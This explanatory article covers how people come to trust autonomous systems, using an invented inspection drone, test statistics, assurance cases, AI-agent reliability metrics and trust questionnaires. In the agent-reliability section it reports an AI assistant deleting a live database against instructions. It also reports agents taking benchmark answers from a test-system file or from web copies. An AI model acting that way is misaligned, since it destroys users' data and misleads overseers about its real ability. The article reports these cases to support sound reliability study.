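# Establishing and Maintaining Human Trust in an Autonomous System's Perception and Decisions

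## What it means to trust a machine's perception and judgement

An autonomous system is a machine that gathers information about its surroundings, interprets it and chooses what to do with little direction from a person. Few machines are fully autonomous. *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (National Research Council, 2014), a study of how such machines might enter US airspace, uses the phrase "increasingly autonomous" instead and describes a spectrum from ordinary autopilots to aircraft that could fly without a pilot. As a machine moves along that spectrum, the people around it do less of the task and more supervising. The study argues that this makes the human role more important, because people still have to make sure that the design, testing and monitoring are sound.

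The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system and can accept, check or override what it does. Operators rarely have time to redo the machine's work, and a machine that needed constant checking would save little labour. The operator therefore has to judge from limited evidence whether the machine has perceived its situation correctly and whether the action it chooses is acceptable. Researchers study this judgement as a question of trust. Much of the early work concerned cockpits, ships and factories, but the same terms are now used in other fields. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies them to AI agents that support people's decisions under time pressure.

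A fictional inspection drone illustrates the terms. It flies close beneath a bridge and photographs the steel to check for cracks, while one supervisor on the river bank watches a map and a video feed. When something blocks the planned route, the drone must detect it and then reroute, wait or land. The supervisor can take the controls or let the drone continue.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

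The most widely used definition in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. A supervisor who knew exactly what a drone would do, or who had nothing to lose if it crashed, would not need to trust it.

Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. To separate these definitions, Lee and See used a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of accepting the machine's action, delegating to it, or leaving it alone. Trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator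 may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, whatever the level of trust.

The gap between trusting a machine and relying on it is wide enough to call research findings into question. Surveys regularly show a strong link between trust in self-driving vehicles and the intention to use them, but *Does Trust Even Matter?* (2025) reports behavioural evidence of a disconnect between the trust people express and their decisions about using these vehicles. Anyone studying whether a supervisor relies on a drone should therefore observe how the supervisor uses the controls, and ask about trust separately.

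A system's trustworthiness is its actual competence relative to the authority it holds, meaning what it may do without a person's approval, and to the consequences of its actions. It does not depend on whether anyone has measured that competence. Reliability is a narrower property, the probability that the system performs a given task correctly under stated conditions. A drone might detect 98 per cent of obstacles in daylight both over an empty river and over a crowded footpath. Its detection is equally reliable in both places, but the drone is less trustworthy over the footpath because a miss there could injure someone.

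Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust is more trust than the system's trustworthiness supports, and undertrust (Lee and See's word is distrust) is less. Calibration describes an overall level of trust, and a later section gives formulas for it. Discrimination is the separate skill of relying on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. If the drone proposes 100 detours, of which 90 are sound, a supervisor who accepts 90 at random accepts as many proposals as are sound, but on average lets through nine of the ten bad ones and blocks nine good ones.

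These quantities move separately. In each row of the table below, the supervisor's trust starts out matched to the drone's trustworthiness.

| Event | Trustworthiness | Trust | Reliance | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software update weakens the detection of thin cables, and nobody tells the supervisor | Falls | Same | Same | Overtrust |
| The supervisor reads about another maker's drone crashing, but company procedure still requires automatic flight | Same | Falls | Same | Undertrust |
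| Radio calls leave the supervisor too busy to check proposed detours | Same | Same | Rises | Still matched |
| Engineers improve the obstacle detector, and the supervisor watches the tests | Rises | Rises | Same | Still matched |

Calibration depends on both a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness, so it changes only if at least one of them does, though it can stay the same when both change. If a software update makes the system less trustworthy, a supervisor can become overtrusting without any change in attitude or behaviour. This is difficult for anyone managing the system, because neither a questionnaire nor a log of the controls would reveal the problem.

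### People, machine and environment

A short framework from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation with a centre for aviation research, relates these terms to one another. Andrew Lacher, Robert Grabowski and Steve Cook first presented it at a 2014 symposium, in *Autonomy, Trust, and Transportation*, and MITRE updated it in *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017). The framework's three main factors are people, the machine, and the environment in which they operate together.

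Operators, developers, buyers, regulators and members of the public each form a view of the machine from evidence they observe themselves, evidence others present to them, and their own experience and culture. MITRE gives the example of a car that parks itself. A teenager who grew up with smartphones is likely to have more confidence in it than a man in his sixties who still changes his own oil, even though the car parks equally well for both.

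That difference leads to the framework's central distinction, between the machine's competence and a person's confidence in it. Competence depends on the system's architecture and how well the engineers built it, and it exists even if nobody can assess it accurately. Confidence depends only partly on test results, because people also want to see the machine do the right thing for the right reasons. A supervisor who sees a drone stop in front of a pillar will feel differently about it after learning that it stopped because its battery was low.

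The environment sets the circumstances in which a person judges the machine, and it also supplies the machine's sensor data, so MITRE counts reading the context correctly as a critical part of competence. A drone's good performance over open water is little evidence of how it would perform among scaffolding.

MITRE concludes that the trust people place in a system should not exceed its trustworthiness. The next sentence of the framework restates this as a rule that a system's authority should correspond to the competence it has demonstrated, given the circumstances and the potential consequences. MITRE presents the two rules as equivalent, but they differ in two ways. An organisation can decide what a drone is permitted to do, whereas it can only influence how much a supervisor trusts the drone. The rule about trust also sets only an upper limit, so a supervisor who completely distrusts an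 excellent drone still complies with it, while the rule about authority excludes granting too little as well as too much.

MITRE acknowledges that trustworthiness may be hard to observe or measure, and that it grows harder to assess as systems become more complex. In practice, people compare their trust with an estimate of trustworthiness, and that estimate can be wrong. MITRE suggests beginning with tight limits on what the system may do, so that failures do little harm, and relaxing those limits as confidence grows, much as US regulators let twin-engine airliners fly progressively further from diversion airports.

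### Perceiving the situation and choosing an action

Confidence in a drone can mean confidence that it perceives its circumstances correctly, or that it makes good decisions based on what it perceives. The National Research Council separated the two when it wrote that deploying such systems would require mechanisms for establishing and maintaining trust in both their ability to perceive relevant circumstances and their ability to make acceptable decisions.

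The committee described the machine's work as a four-step loop taken from a model of air combat: observe, orient, decide and act. Sensors gather data. The machine then combines and interprets the data, much of which roboticists call perception. Next it selects an action that serves the task, carries it out, and observes the result as the loop starts again. A digital flight control system may run through thirty cycles a second, too many for a person to follow one by one.

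The committee ranks perception tasks by difficulty. Detecting that an object is present in a given place is relatively easy, identifying it is much harder, working out what it means for the task is harder still, and predicting what it will do next is hardest. Beneath the bridge, the drone might detect something eight metres ahead, identify it as a rope, work out that the rope crosses the planned route, and predict that the wind will swing it towards the only gap. A supervisor could have good reason to trust the drone to detect the rope but no reason to trust its prediction of how the rope will move.

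Operators do not always judge a system's functions separately. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust is tied to particular functions and modes of a system. A supervisor whose trust has low functional specificity trusts all of a drone's functions equally, so a camera fault will also lower their trust in its route planning.

Even a careful supervisor often cannot tell whether the drone's perception or its judgement failed. Suppose the drone breaks off the inspection and lands. Glare off the water may have made it detect an obstacle across every route when there was none, in which case landing was a sensible response to what it perceived. Or it may have correctly detected one hanging rope with ample room on either side, but landed because its rule for landing was far too cautious. A supervisor on the river bank would see the same thing in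 both cases. Good results are no easier to interpret, since a gust may turn the drone away from a cable it never detected.

A little arithmetic shows why more flights do not solve the problem. Assume that a wrong picture always leads to an unacceptable action. The chance of an acceptable outcome is then

P(acceptable outcome) = P(correct picture) × P(acceptable action, given a correct picture).

One drone perceives correctly 95 per cent of the time and, when it does, acts acceptably 98 per cent of the time. A second drone has these figures reversed. Both produce acceptable outcomes 93.1 per cent of the time. The outcomes of thousands of flights would give a precise estimate of that overall rate, but not of the separate rates for perception and action. Yet the drones need different remedies. The supervisor might keep the first out of poor light and ask to approve the second's detours in advance.

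Separating a machine's perception from its judgement requires information about its internal processes. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the US Department of Defense, judged that engineers can in principle diagnose a system's perception, reasoning and selection of actions, but will need new instrumentation to do so. The National Research Council similarly suggested that autonomous systems may need an equivalent of the flight data recorder so that investigators can reconstruct the basis for a decision.

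In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a woman in Arizona. According to *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military human-machine teams, investigators found that the system recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulation but did poorly at detecting, classifying or responding to other objects and to pedestrians who behaved unexpectedly, for instance by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle. Detecting and classifying are part of perception, while responding is part of decision-making. An observer could not have told from the collision alone how much of the fault lay in each, and the good simulation results gave no warning of problems in either.

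### Two senses of static and dynamic

In 2013 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on trust and autonomous systems. In the preface, the organisers asked participants to consider the static and dynamic aspects of trust. "Static" and "dynamic" can describe two different contrasts, and readers get confused when they mistake one for the other.

Trust can be static, fixed before operation by tests, a certificate or a reputation, or dynamic, revised as the person watches the system work. Part of the trust a person starts with does not depend on the particular machine. Researchers call this general tendency to trust machines "trust propensity" or "dispositional trust". It varies widely. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. They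 distinguish dispositional trust from situational trust, which depends on the circumstances of use, and from learned trust. Two supervisors with no evidence about a drone can therefore start their first shift with very different levels of trust in it.

The other contrast is between measuring trust once and tracking it over time. A single questionnaire at the end of a shift is a static measurement, even if the supervisor's trust rose and fell all day.

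Two supervisors work alternate shifts and rate their trust in the drone from 0 to 100. Their case shows most clearly what a single rating can hide.

| Flights completed | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 15 | 70 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 40 |

After the tenth flight, both supervisors score 60 on the questionnaire, but A's score is rising by two points a flight and B's is falling by two. A manager who surveys them only then may conclude that they regard the drone in the same way. If the drone's trustworthiness justified a steady 60, A would be moving from undertrust to overtrust and B in the opposite direction, so the same advice to both would be wrong for at least one of them. Averaging their scores would also hide these changes, because the mean is 60 at every point in the table.

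Researchers were slow to study curves of this kind systematically. Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, an experimental study of automated driving, still wrote that researchers did not fully understand how trust builds up and changes during use or which variables influence it.

### Why errors in either direction are costly

Lee and See describe accidents that followed from too much trust in automation. Pilots of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control while it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Overtrust also reinforces itself. The National Research Council observed that operators who come to depend on automation lose practice in the manual skills they would need if it failed, and can then be reluctant to take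 over even when the automation is clearly faulty. Gradual failures are especially dangerous because they may give no obvious sign until it is late to act.

Undertrust gets less attention than overtrust, but it also does harm. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. A supervisor who takes over from the drone at every alert slows the inspection, and also makes it more dangerous if the drone flies better near steel than the supervisor does. The National Research Council warned that unwarranted scepticism might lead the public to demand laws that restrict a technology more than necessary. It also warned that excessive trust can cause accidents, after which trust can be very hard to regain. Overtrust can therefore lead to undertrust, which is a good reason not to treat extra confidence as harmless.

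Civil aviation already had an elaborate process for deciding which machines may fly. Engineers verify that a system meets its specification, validate that it serves its purpose, and submit it for certification. Yet the committee named trust in adaptive and nondeterministic systems as one of four particularly challenging barriers to autonomy in aviation. An adaptive system changes its behaviour with experience, and a nondeterministic system may respond differently to identical inputs. Existing test methods assume that a known input yields a predictable output, and that assumption fails for both. If a drone keeps learning after it passes a test, the result may no longer describe how it behaves.

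The committee also held that verification, validation and certification, though necessary, would not be enough to create trust, even once suitable methods existed. In its view, trust comes from evidence and experience and is not an innate feature of the system. A 2011 survey cited by the committee shows some of the public reluctance that certification would have to overcome. Of the respondents, 63 per cent would support autonomous cargo aircraft with no pilot on board, but only 8 per cent would support such aircraft for passengers. With a pilot on board who could intervene in an emergency, support rose to 90 per cent for cargo aircraft and 77 per cent for passenger aircraft. The survey measured support for a hypothetical service, not trust or reliance, but the larger rise for passenger aircraft suggests how much people value someone who can override the machine when lives are at stake.

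In AIAA's *Getting Past Barriers to Embrace Profound Changes in Civil Aviation* (2016), John-Paul Clarke, who co-chaired the committee, said that people speak of looking into someone's eyes before trusting them, and asked, "But whose eyes do you look into on an autonomous vehicle?" The committee proposed building trust in machines somewhat as people build it in one another, from confidence about how the other will behave under difficult and unforeseen conditions. For a machine, that means estimating the limits of its performance and of the actions it might take, and stating how much confidence the estimates deserve.

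## Estimating how much trust the system deserves before it is used

When a supervisor has no evidence about the drone, their starting level of trust comes mostly from trust propensity. To set a justified starting level, the people responsible state the conditions in which the drone will work and list its functions and the harm each could cause by failing. They then test the drone's perception and decisions, first separately and then together.

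For a bridge inspection, the operating conditions include the light, the wind, the distance from the steel, the kinds of obstacles, the quality of the radio link and whatever lies underneath. They come first because every later figure holds only under those conditions. Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, warns that robots' sensors degrade in poor weather and that vehicles relying on satellite positioning can go far off course when they lose the signal or receive a fake one. A bridge deck blocks much of the sky, so a drone that holds its position well over an open field may drift under a bridge.

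The list of harms determines how strict the tests must be. Aviation regulators class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and permit a lower probability for each more severe class. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on this practice when they designed tests for AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. An organisation could set limits for the drone in the same way. The rates below are invented.

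| Failure | Likely harm | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for an obstacle that does not exist | A few lost minutes | 1 in 10 approaches |
| Strikes the steel at walking pace over empty water | A broken propeller | 1 in 20 approaches |
| Fails to fly home after losing its radio link | An uncontrolled landing in the river | 1 in 100 losses of the link |
| Strikes a cable above a busy footpath | Injury to a passer-by | 1 in 10,000 approaches |

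A single weakness, such as poor detection of thin cables, could cause both the broken propeller and the injury, but the acceptable rates of the two differ by a factor of 500.

### Testing the parts and then the whole

Engineers can test perception alone by hanging ropes, pipes and netting at surveyed positions, flying the drone past them, and comparing its detections with what is really there. They can test decisions alone by giving the planning software the true positions of obstacles in a simulator and judging each choice against rules written beforehand.

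Suppose the drone detects 95 per cent of obstacles and acts acceptably on 98 per cent of those it detects. Of 1,000 obstacles, it detects 950 and handles 931 acceptably. It fails to detect or mishandles the other 69.

A supervisor who knows only the 98 per cent figure expects about 20 failures but gets 69, and is also likely to guard against the wrong ones. In 50 of the 69, the drone never detected the obstacle, so it proposed no detour and raised no alert. Reviewing every proposed detour perfectly would prevent only the other 19 failures and raise the success rate from 93.1 to 95 per cent. Watching the video for obstacles the drone has missed would help more.

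The 95 per cent detection rate is an average across lighting conditions. Perhaps 800 of the obstacles appeared in clear light, where the drone detected 99 per cent, and 200 in glare, where it detected 79 per cent. If its decisions are equally good in both, it handles 97 per cent of obstacles in clear light and 77 per cent in glare. A supervisor starting work on a bright evening, when glare is likely, needs the 77 per cent figure.

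Multiplying the results of separate tests gives only a prediction of how the whole drone will perform. The planner received exact positions in the simulator, but in flight the positions may arrive late or be half a metre out, and it may choose worse detours as a result. If the complete drone handled 900 obstacles instead of the predicted 931, engineers would know that the parts interfere with each other and could look for the reason. Flying the complete drone also tests the part that carries out the chosen action, which Nahavandi treats as a separate execution unit. A drone can detect a rope, choose a good detour and still hit the rope because its motors respond too slowly in a gust.

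The system being assessed also includes the supervisor. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it can be depended on to do its job well when people use it correctly, to avoid doing undesirable things, and to be used correctly by the people it is meant to work with. The last condition is easy to overlook. Tate describes software for reading medical images that helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinical practice, it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that physicians behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Trials of the drone should therefore include ordinary supervisors working ordinary shifts, with radio calls and paperwork to distract them.

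### How much a clean test record proves

Some functions will pass every test. Suppose engineers cut the radio link 300 times and the drone flies home each time. Its true failure rate, p, need not be zero. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

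The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 trials the bound is 1 per cent. A drone that failed 1 per cent of the time would get through all 300 trials only about one time in twenty, so a clean record is a good reason to think the rate is lower. The same record cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 200, because a drone with that rate would still get through all 300 trials 22 per cent of the time.

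A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. The engineers would then need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

Rare, serious failures are much harder to exclude. Confirming the limit of 1 in 10,000 for hitting a cable above a footpath would take 30,000 clean approaches. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, demonstrating that through flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. The National Research Council saw simulation as part of the answer, because a computer can run millions of scenarios quickly. But three million clean simulated flights would bound the failure rate only in the simulator, and Uber's car had recognised pedestrians very accurately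 in simulation.

The calculation also depends on each trial supplying separate evidence. Suppose the engineers ran 30 trials at each of ten bridges, and the layout of the bridge entirely determined whether the drone got home. The last 29 trials at each bridge would then repeat the first, so the engineers would have ten separate results instead of 300, and the upper bound would be 26 per cent. If trials at the same bridge only tend to have the same result, the evidence is worth between ten and 300 separate trials.

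Restarting a test after a failure causes a similar problem. A team might adjust the software each time the drone fails, then start again until it gets 300 successes in a row. If the adjustments don't help and the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the team still has about an even chance of a clean run within fourteen attempts. Any report of a clean run should therefore include the failed attempts that came before it.

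The bound also does not apply to new conditions. If 240 of the 300 trials took place in calm air and 60 in strong wind, the bound for strong wind is about 5 per cent. If none took place in snow, the trials provide no bound for snow.

### Assurance cases

No practical number of flights can establish the risk of the worst failures, so developers have to combine test results with other evidence and explain why the combination is enough. They can do this with an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. Tate reports that safety and cybersecurity engineers routinely use assurance cases, and that international standards bodies have adopted them as the preferred way to establish that an engineered system is trustworthy.

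For the drone, the main claim might be that it can inspect the bridge in clear light, over empty water, without asking the supervisor to approve each detour. One supporting argument would be that it strikes the steel in fewer than 1 in 20 approaches, with the joint flights as evidence. Another would be that it cannot stray over the footpath, with tests of its software boundary as evidence. A third would be that supervisors notice glare and stop the flight in time. If nobody has timed supervisors doing this, matching each argument to its evidence reveals a gap that would be hard to see in a folder of successful flight reports.

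Tate recommends using assurance cases instead of talking about "building in trust". He argues that different people need different evidence before they trust a system. A vendor wants to know that the product will be profitable and the liability tolerable, while a regulator wants to know that it complies with the law. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. That may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators, and no feature of the aircraft could have satisfied both.

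Tate makes the same objection to calls for transparency. An explanation that helps an operator decide when to rely on a machine is seldom the one a regulator needs to approve it. He proposes that developers name each group whose confidence they need, the claim they are making to that group, the evidence for it and the level of confidence required. The purpose of testing is then to supply whatever evidence the arguments lack.

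This dispute is partly about words. Palmer and Zwillinger, two engineers whom Tate criticises, wrote that trust, like quality, must be built in from the start, and they mostly meant that engineers should build trustworthy systems. Tate would not disagree, and he accepts that early design choices affect how well people work with a machine and that later changes to training or the interface often cannot make up for bad ones. His stronger point is that developers cannot produce appropriate trust on their own, because finding out what customers, users and the public need takes trial and error with those people.

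Tate argues for assurance cases but does not compare how systems fare with and without them. A well-organised case can also be wrong, for instance if every flight cited as evidence took place in better weather than the drone will meet. The advantage of an assurance case is that a critic can find the weak step and challenge it.

### Why a certificate can go out of date

Nahavandi takes the more traditional view that building trust in autonomous systems requires certification, in which a regulator formally confirms a system's expected performance. However, a certificate covers the system as the regulator examined it, and may not apply once the system has learned or been updated.

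The 300 clean trials, for example, are evidence only about the software version they tested. If engineers change the battery display, they can argue that the old results still apply to obstacle detection, but if they retrain the obstacle detector, they have to start counting clean approaches to obstacles from zero again. If the drone learns after every flight, each trial tested a slightly different version of the software.

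Even without changes, a complex system may have too many possible behaviours to check. Engineers commonly test aircraft software with many scripts that cover the expected inputs and configurations. The National Research Council judged that faster computers would not keep up with the exponential growth in combinations. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give about a million combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. The council therefore called for methods that go beyond comparing inputs with outputs, and for ways to characterise and limit the behaviour of adaptive systems throughout their life cycle.

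More recent researchers broadly agree. In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues gathered 128 works and found several authors who hold that learning systems need continuing verification instead of a single certification. Their model combines a system's ability to do its job with its "assessability", the extent to which people can check that ability and justify their confidence in it. They concede that methods for verifying a system as it changes still have gaps, so regulators don't yet have a complete replacement for certification.

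Certificates remain useful for the parts of a system that do not change. The National Research Council's example is geofencing, software that keeps an aircraft inside a fixed volume of air. The council expected regulators would probably need to certify the geofence even if they had not certified the aircraft's other systems. A certified geofence could keep the drone away from the footpath no matter how its obstacle detector changed, but it would not help the drone detect cables inside that volume.

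### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Test evidence is even harder to interpret for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. Rabanser and colleagues point out that reliability in the usual engineering sense requires an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of tasks and a limited range of conditions. A bridge inspection nearly meets all three requirements, but an agent that browses the web meets none of them, because it may reach a correct answer in an unsafe way, may encounter any page or instruction, and works with software and data that keep changing.

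They therefore measured agents' behavior with twelve metrics in four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They use "reliability" for this whole profile and "accuracy" for the success rate. In the table, calibration and discrimination refer to the agent's stated confidence in its own work, not to an operator's trust in the agent. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

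| Dimension | Metric | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between the mixes of actions in two runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
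| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with deliberate faults divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes such as reordered data fields |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
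| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, within bands of confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where success is 1 and failure is 0 |
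| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each task that had one, weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1 |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall score as the mean of the consistency, robustness and Brier scores. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity.

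The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from one called τ-bench. The other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench were left out because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and asked the agents to rate their own confidence after finishing.

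Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already completed. Most handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models' confidence was better calibrated, but on GAIA it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than older models' confidence did. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

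These results show why an average success rate is a poor basis for trust. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and both succeed in 60 per cent of their runs. The first succeeds in every run of six tasks and fails every run of the other four, so its outcome consistency is 1. The second succeeds in three of the five runs on every task and scores 0.04. An operator can give the first agent the six tasks it does well and do the rest by hand, but must check the second agent's work every time.

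The researchers' online results, in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, show a similar contrast. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80.0 per cent of tasks but scores only 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would give 0.5. The agent with the best overall score succeeds on 74.6 per cent of tasks and scores 0.75 for discrimination. An operator with time to check only the doubtful answers would get far more help from the less accurate agent.

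Accuracy also does not measure how severe failures are. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A success rate would count this as one more failed task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a common pattern in which most of an agent's failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task as well as the result. Even the separate safety score can hide differences in severity, since an agent that commits a minor violation in 40 per cent of tasks and one that commits a severe violation in 10 per cent both score 0.90.

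The overall reliability score has an equally serious weakness if used alone, because it can be higher for an agent that succeeds less often. One agent on Princeton's list succeeds on only 27.6 per cent of tasks and scores 0.76 for reliability, while another succeeds on 52.8 per cent and scores 0.73. An agent that fails at the same task every time counts as consistent, and one that does badly both before and after a change counts as robust. An operator therefore needs both the accuracy figure and the profile.

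The measurements have also had problems. Princeton's researchers corrected their formula for outcome consistency after readers noticed that it gave zero to any task whose runs did not all agree, so the preprint's scores cannot be compared with later ones. They also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file on the test system or from copies on the web, and blocked both. The study used one software set-up for each benchmark and another language model to judge safety. The final results do not cover the newest models, because Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it published them.

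In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether rising accuracy could make the other measures unnecessary. They think it could, but for high-stakes autonomous work they put the threshold at between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent. By the rule of three, confirming those figures would take between 3,000 and 300,000 independent trials without a failure. They doubt that reliability will become perfect in about three years, as a straight line through recent progress would predict, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They present both judgements as opinions.

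How much this matters depends on the agent's authority. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone.

### Writing down the initial level of trust

A supervisor therefore needs more than a single number such as "93 per cent" on the first day. A statement of initial trust should identify the exact system, what it may do and where, the evidence for each function, the known weaknesses, and what the supervisor must do about them. For the inspection drone, this statement could fit on one page.

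| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Airframe, sensors and software version as tested, with learning switched off |
| Authority | May choose its own detours above empty water at walking pace |
| Conditions | Clear light, wind no stronger than in the tests, obstacles of the kinds tested |
| Perception | Detected 792 of 800 obstacles |
| Decisions | Acted acceptably on 776 of those 792 |
| Complete system | Mishandled 24 of 800 obstacles; upper bound on the failure rate about 4 per cent, against a limit of 5 |
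| Loss of radio link | No failures in 300 independent trials; failure rate below 1 per cent |
| Known weaknesses | Missed 42 of 200 obstacles in glare; no tests in snow or above people |
| Supervisor's task | Watch the video for obstacles that the drone ignores, and stop the flight in glare |

The statement also needs expiry conditions, because the drone and its surroundings will change. It should lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if anyone alters the sensors or software, turns learning on, gives the drone more authority or sends it somewhere outside the listed conditions. It should also lapse if the supervisors' training or workload changes, because the tests included supervisors with a particular level of training and workload.

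Poor results in use should also lead the organisation to withdraw the statement and test the drone again, and it should choose the threshold for doing so before the first flight. Ten mishandled obstacles in the first hundred would be a sound threshold, because a drone that mishandled obstacles at exactly the permitted rate of 1 in 20 would reach it only about 3 per cent of the time.

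## Measuring how much a person trusts the system

The one-page statement sets out how much trust the drone deserves, but the organisation also needs to know how much its supervisors actually trust the drone. Trust is an attitude and cannot be observed directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, how they use the controls, and bodily signals such as skin conductance.

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted 30 measures of trust, including 16 kinds of self-report and nine kinds of behaviour. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), a guide for people who test AI systems, reports that more than 60 have been proposed for AI and autonomous systems. Even so, Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

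### The Jian questionnaire

The most widely used published questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a technical report that became a journal article in 2000. The operator rates 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust (for example, "I am wary of the system"), and the other seven express trust (for example, "The system is dependable").

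Researchers score the 12 statements in two ways. Some subtract each distrust rating from 8, so that a high number always means trust, and then average all 12 ratings. Others average the distrust and trust ratings separately. The invented ratings below show how much the choice can matter.

| Statement, shortened | Experienced supervisor | New supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Underhanded | 1 | 1 |
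| 3. I am suspicious of it | 4 | 1 |
| 4. I am wary of it | 5 | 1 |
| 5. Will cause harm | 4 | 1 |
| 6. I am confident in it | 5 | 4 |
| 7. Provides security | 4 | 4 |
| 8. Has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| 9. Dependable | 5 | 4 |
| 10. Reliable | 5 | 4 |
| 11. I can trust it | 5 | 4 |
| 12. I am familiar with it | 7 | 1 |
| **Average distrust** | **3.0** | **1.0** |
| **Average trust** | **5.0** | **3.6** |
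| **Single score** | **5.0** | **5.0** |

The experienced supervisor has confidence in the drone but has seen it miss ropes in glare. The new supervisor has no particular reason to suspect the drone or depend on it. A manager who saw only the single score could not tell the two supervisors apart.

Jian and colleagues asked 120 students how closely words such as "honesty" and "betray" related to trust or to distrust. Across the words, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of about −0.95, so the researchers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale and favoured a single score. But that correlation concerns the meanings of words, and does not show whether someone can trust a particular machine in some respects and distrust it in others.

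Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The machine worked well in one video and failed badly in the other, when the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, so the questionnaire can clearly detect large differences. The correlation between people's trust and distrust scores was only −0.70, and a statistical model that treated trust and distrust as separate factors fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. The researchers therefore strongly recommend scoring trust and distrust separately.

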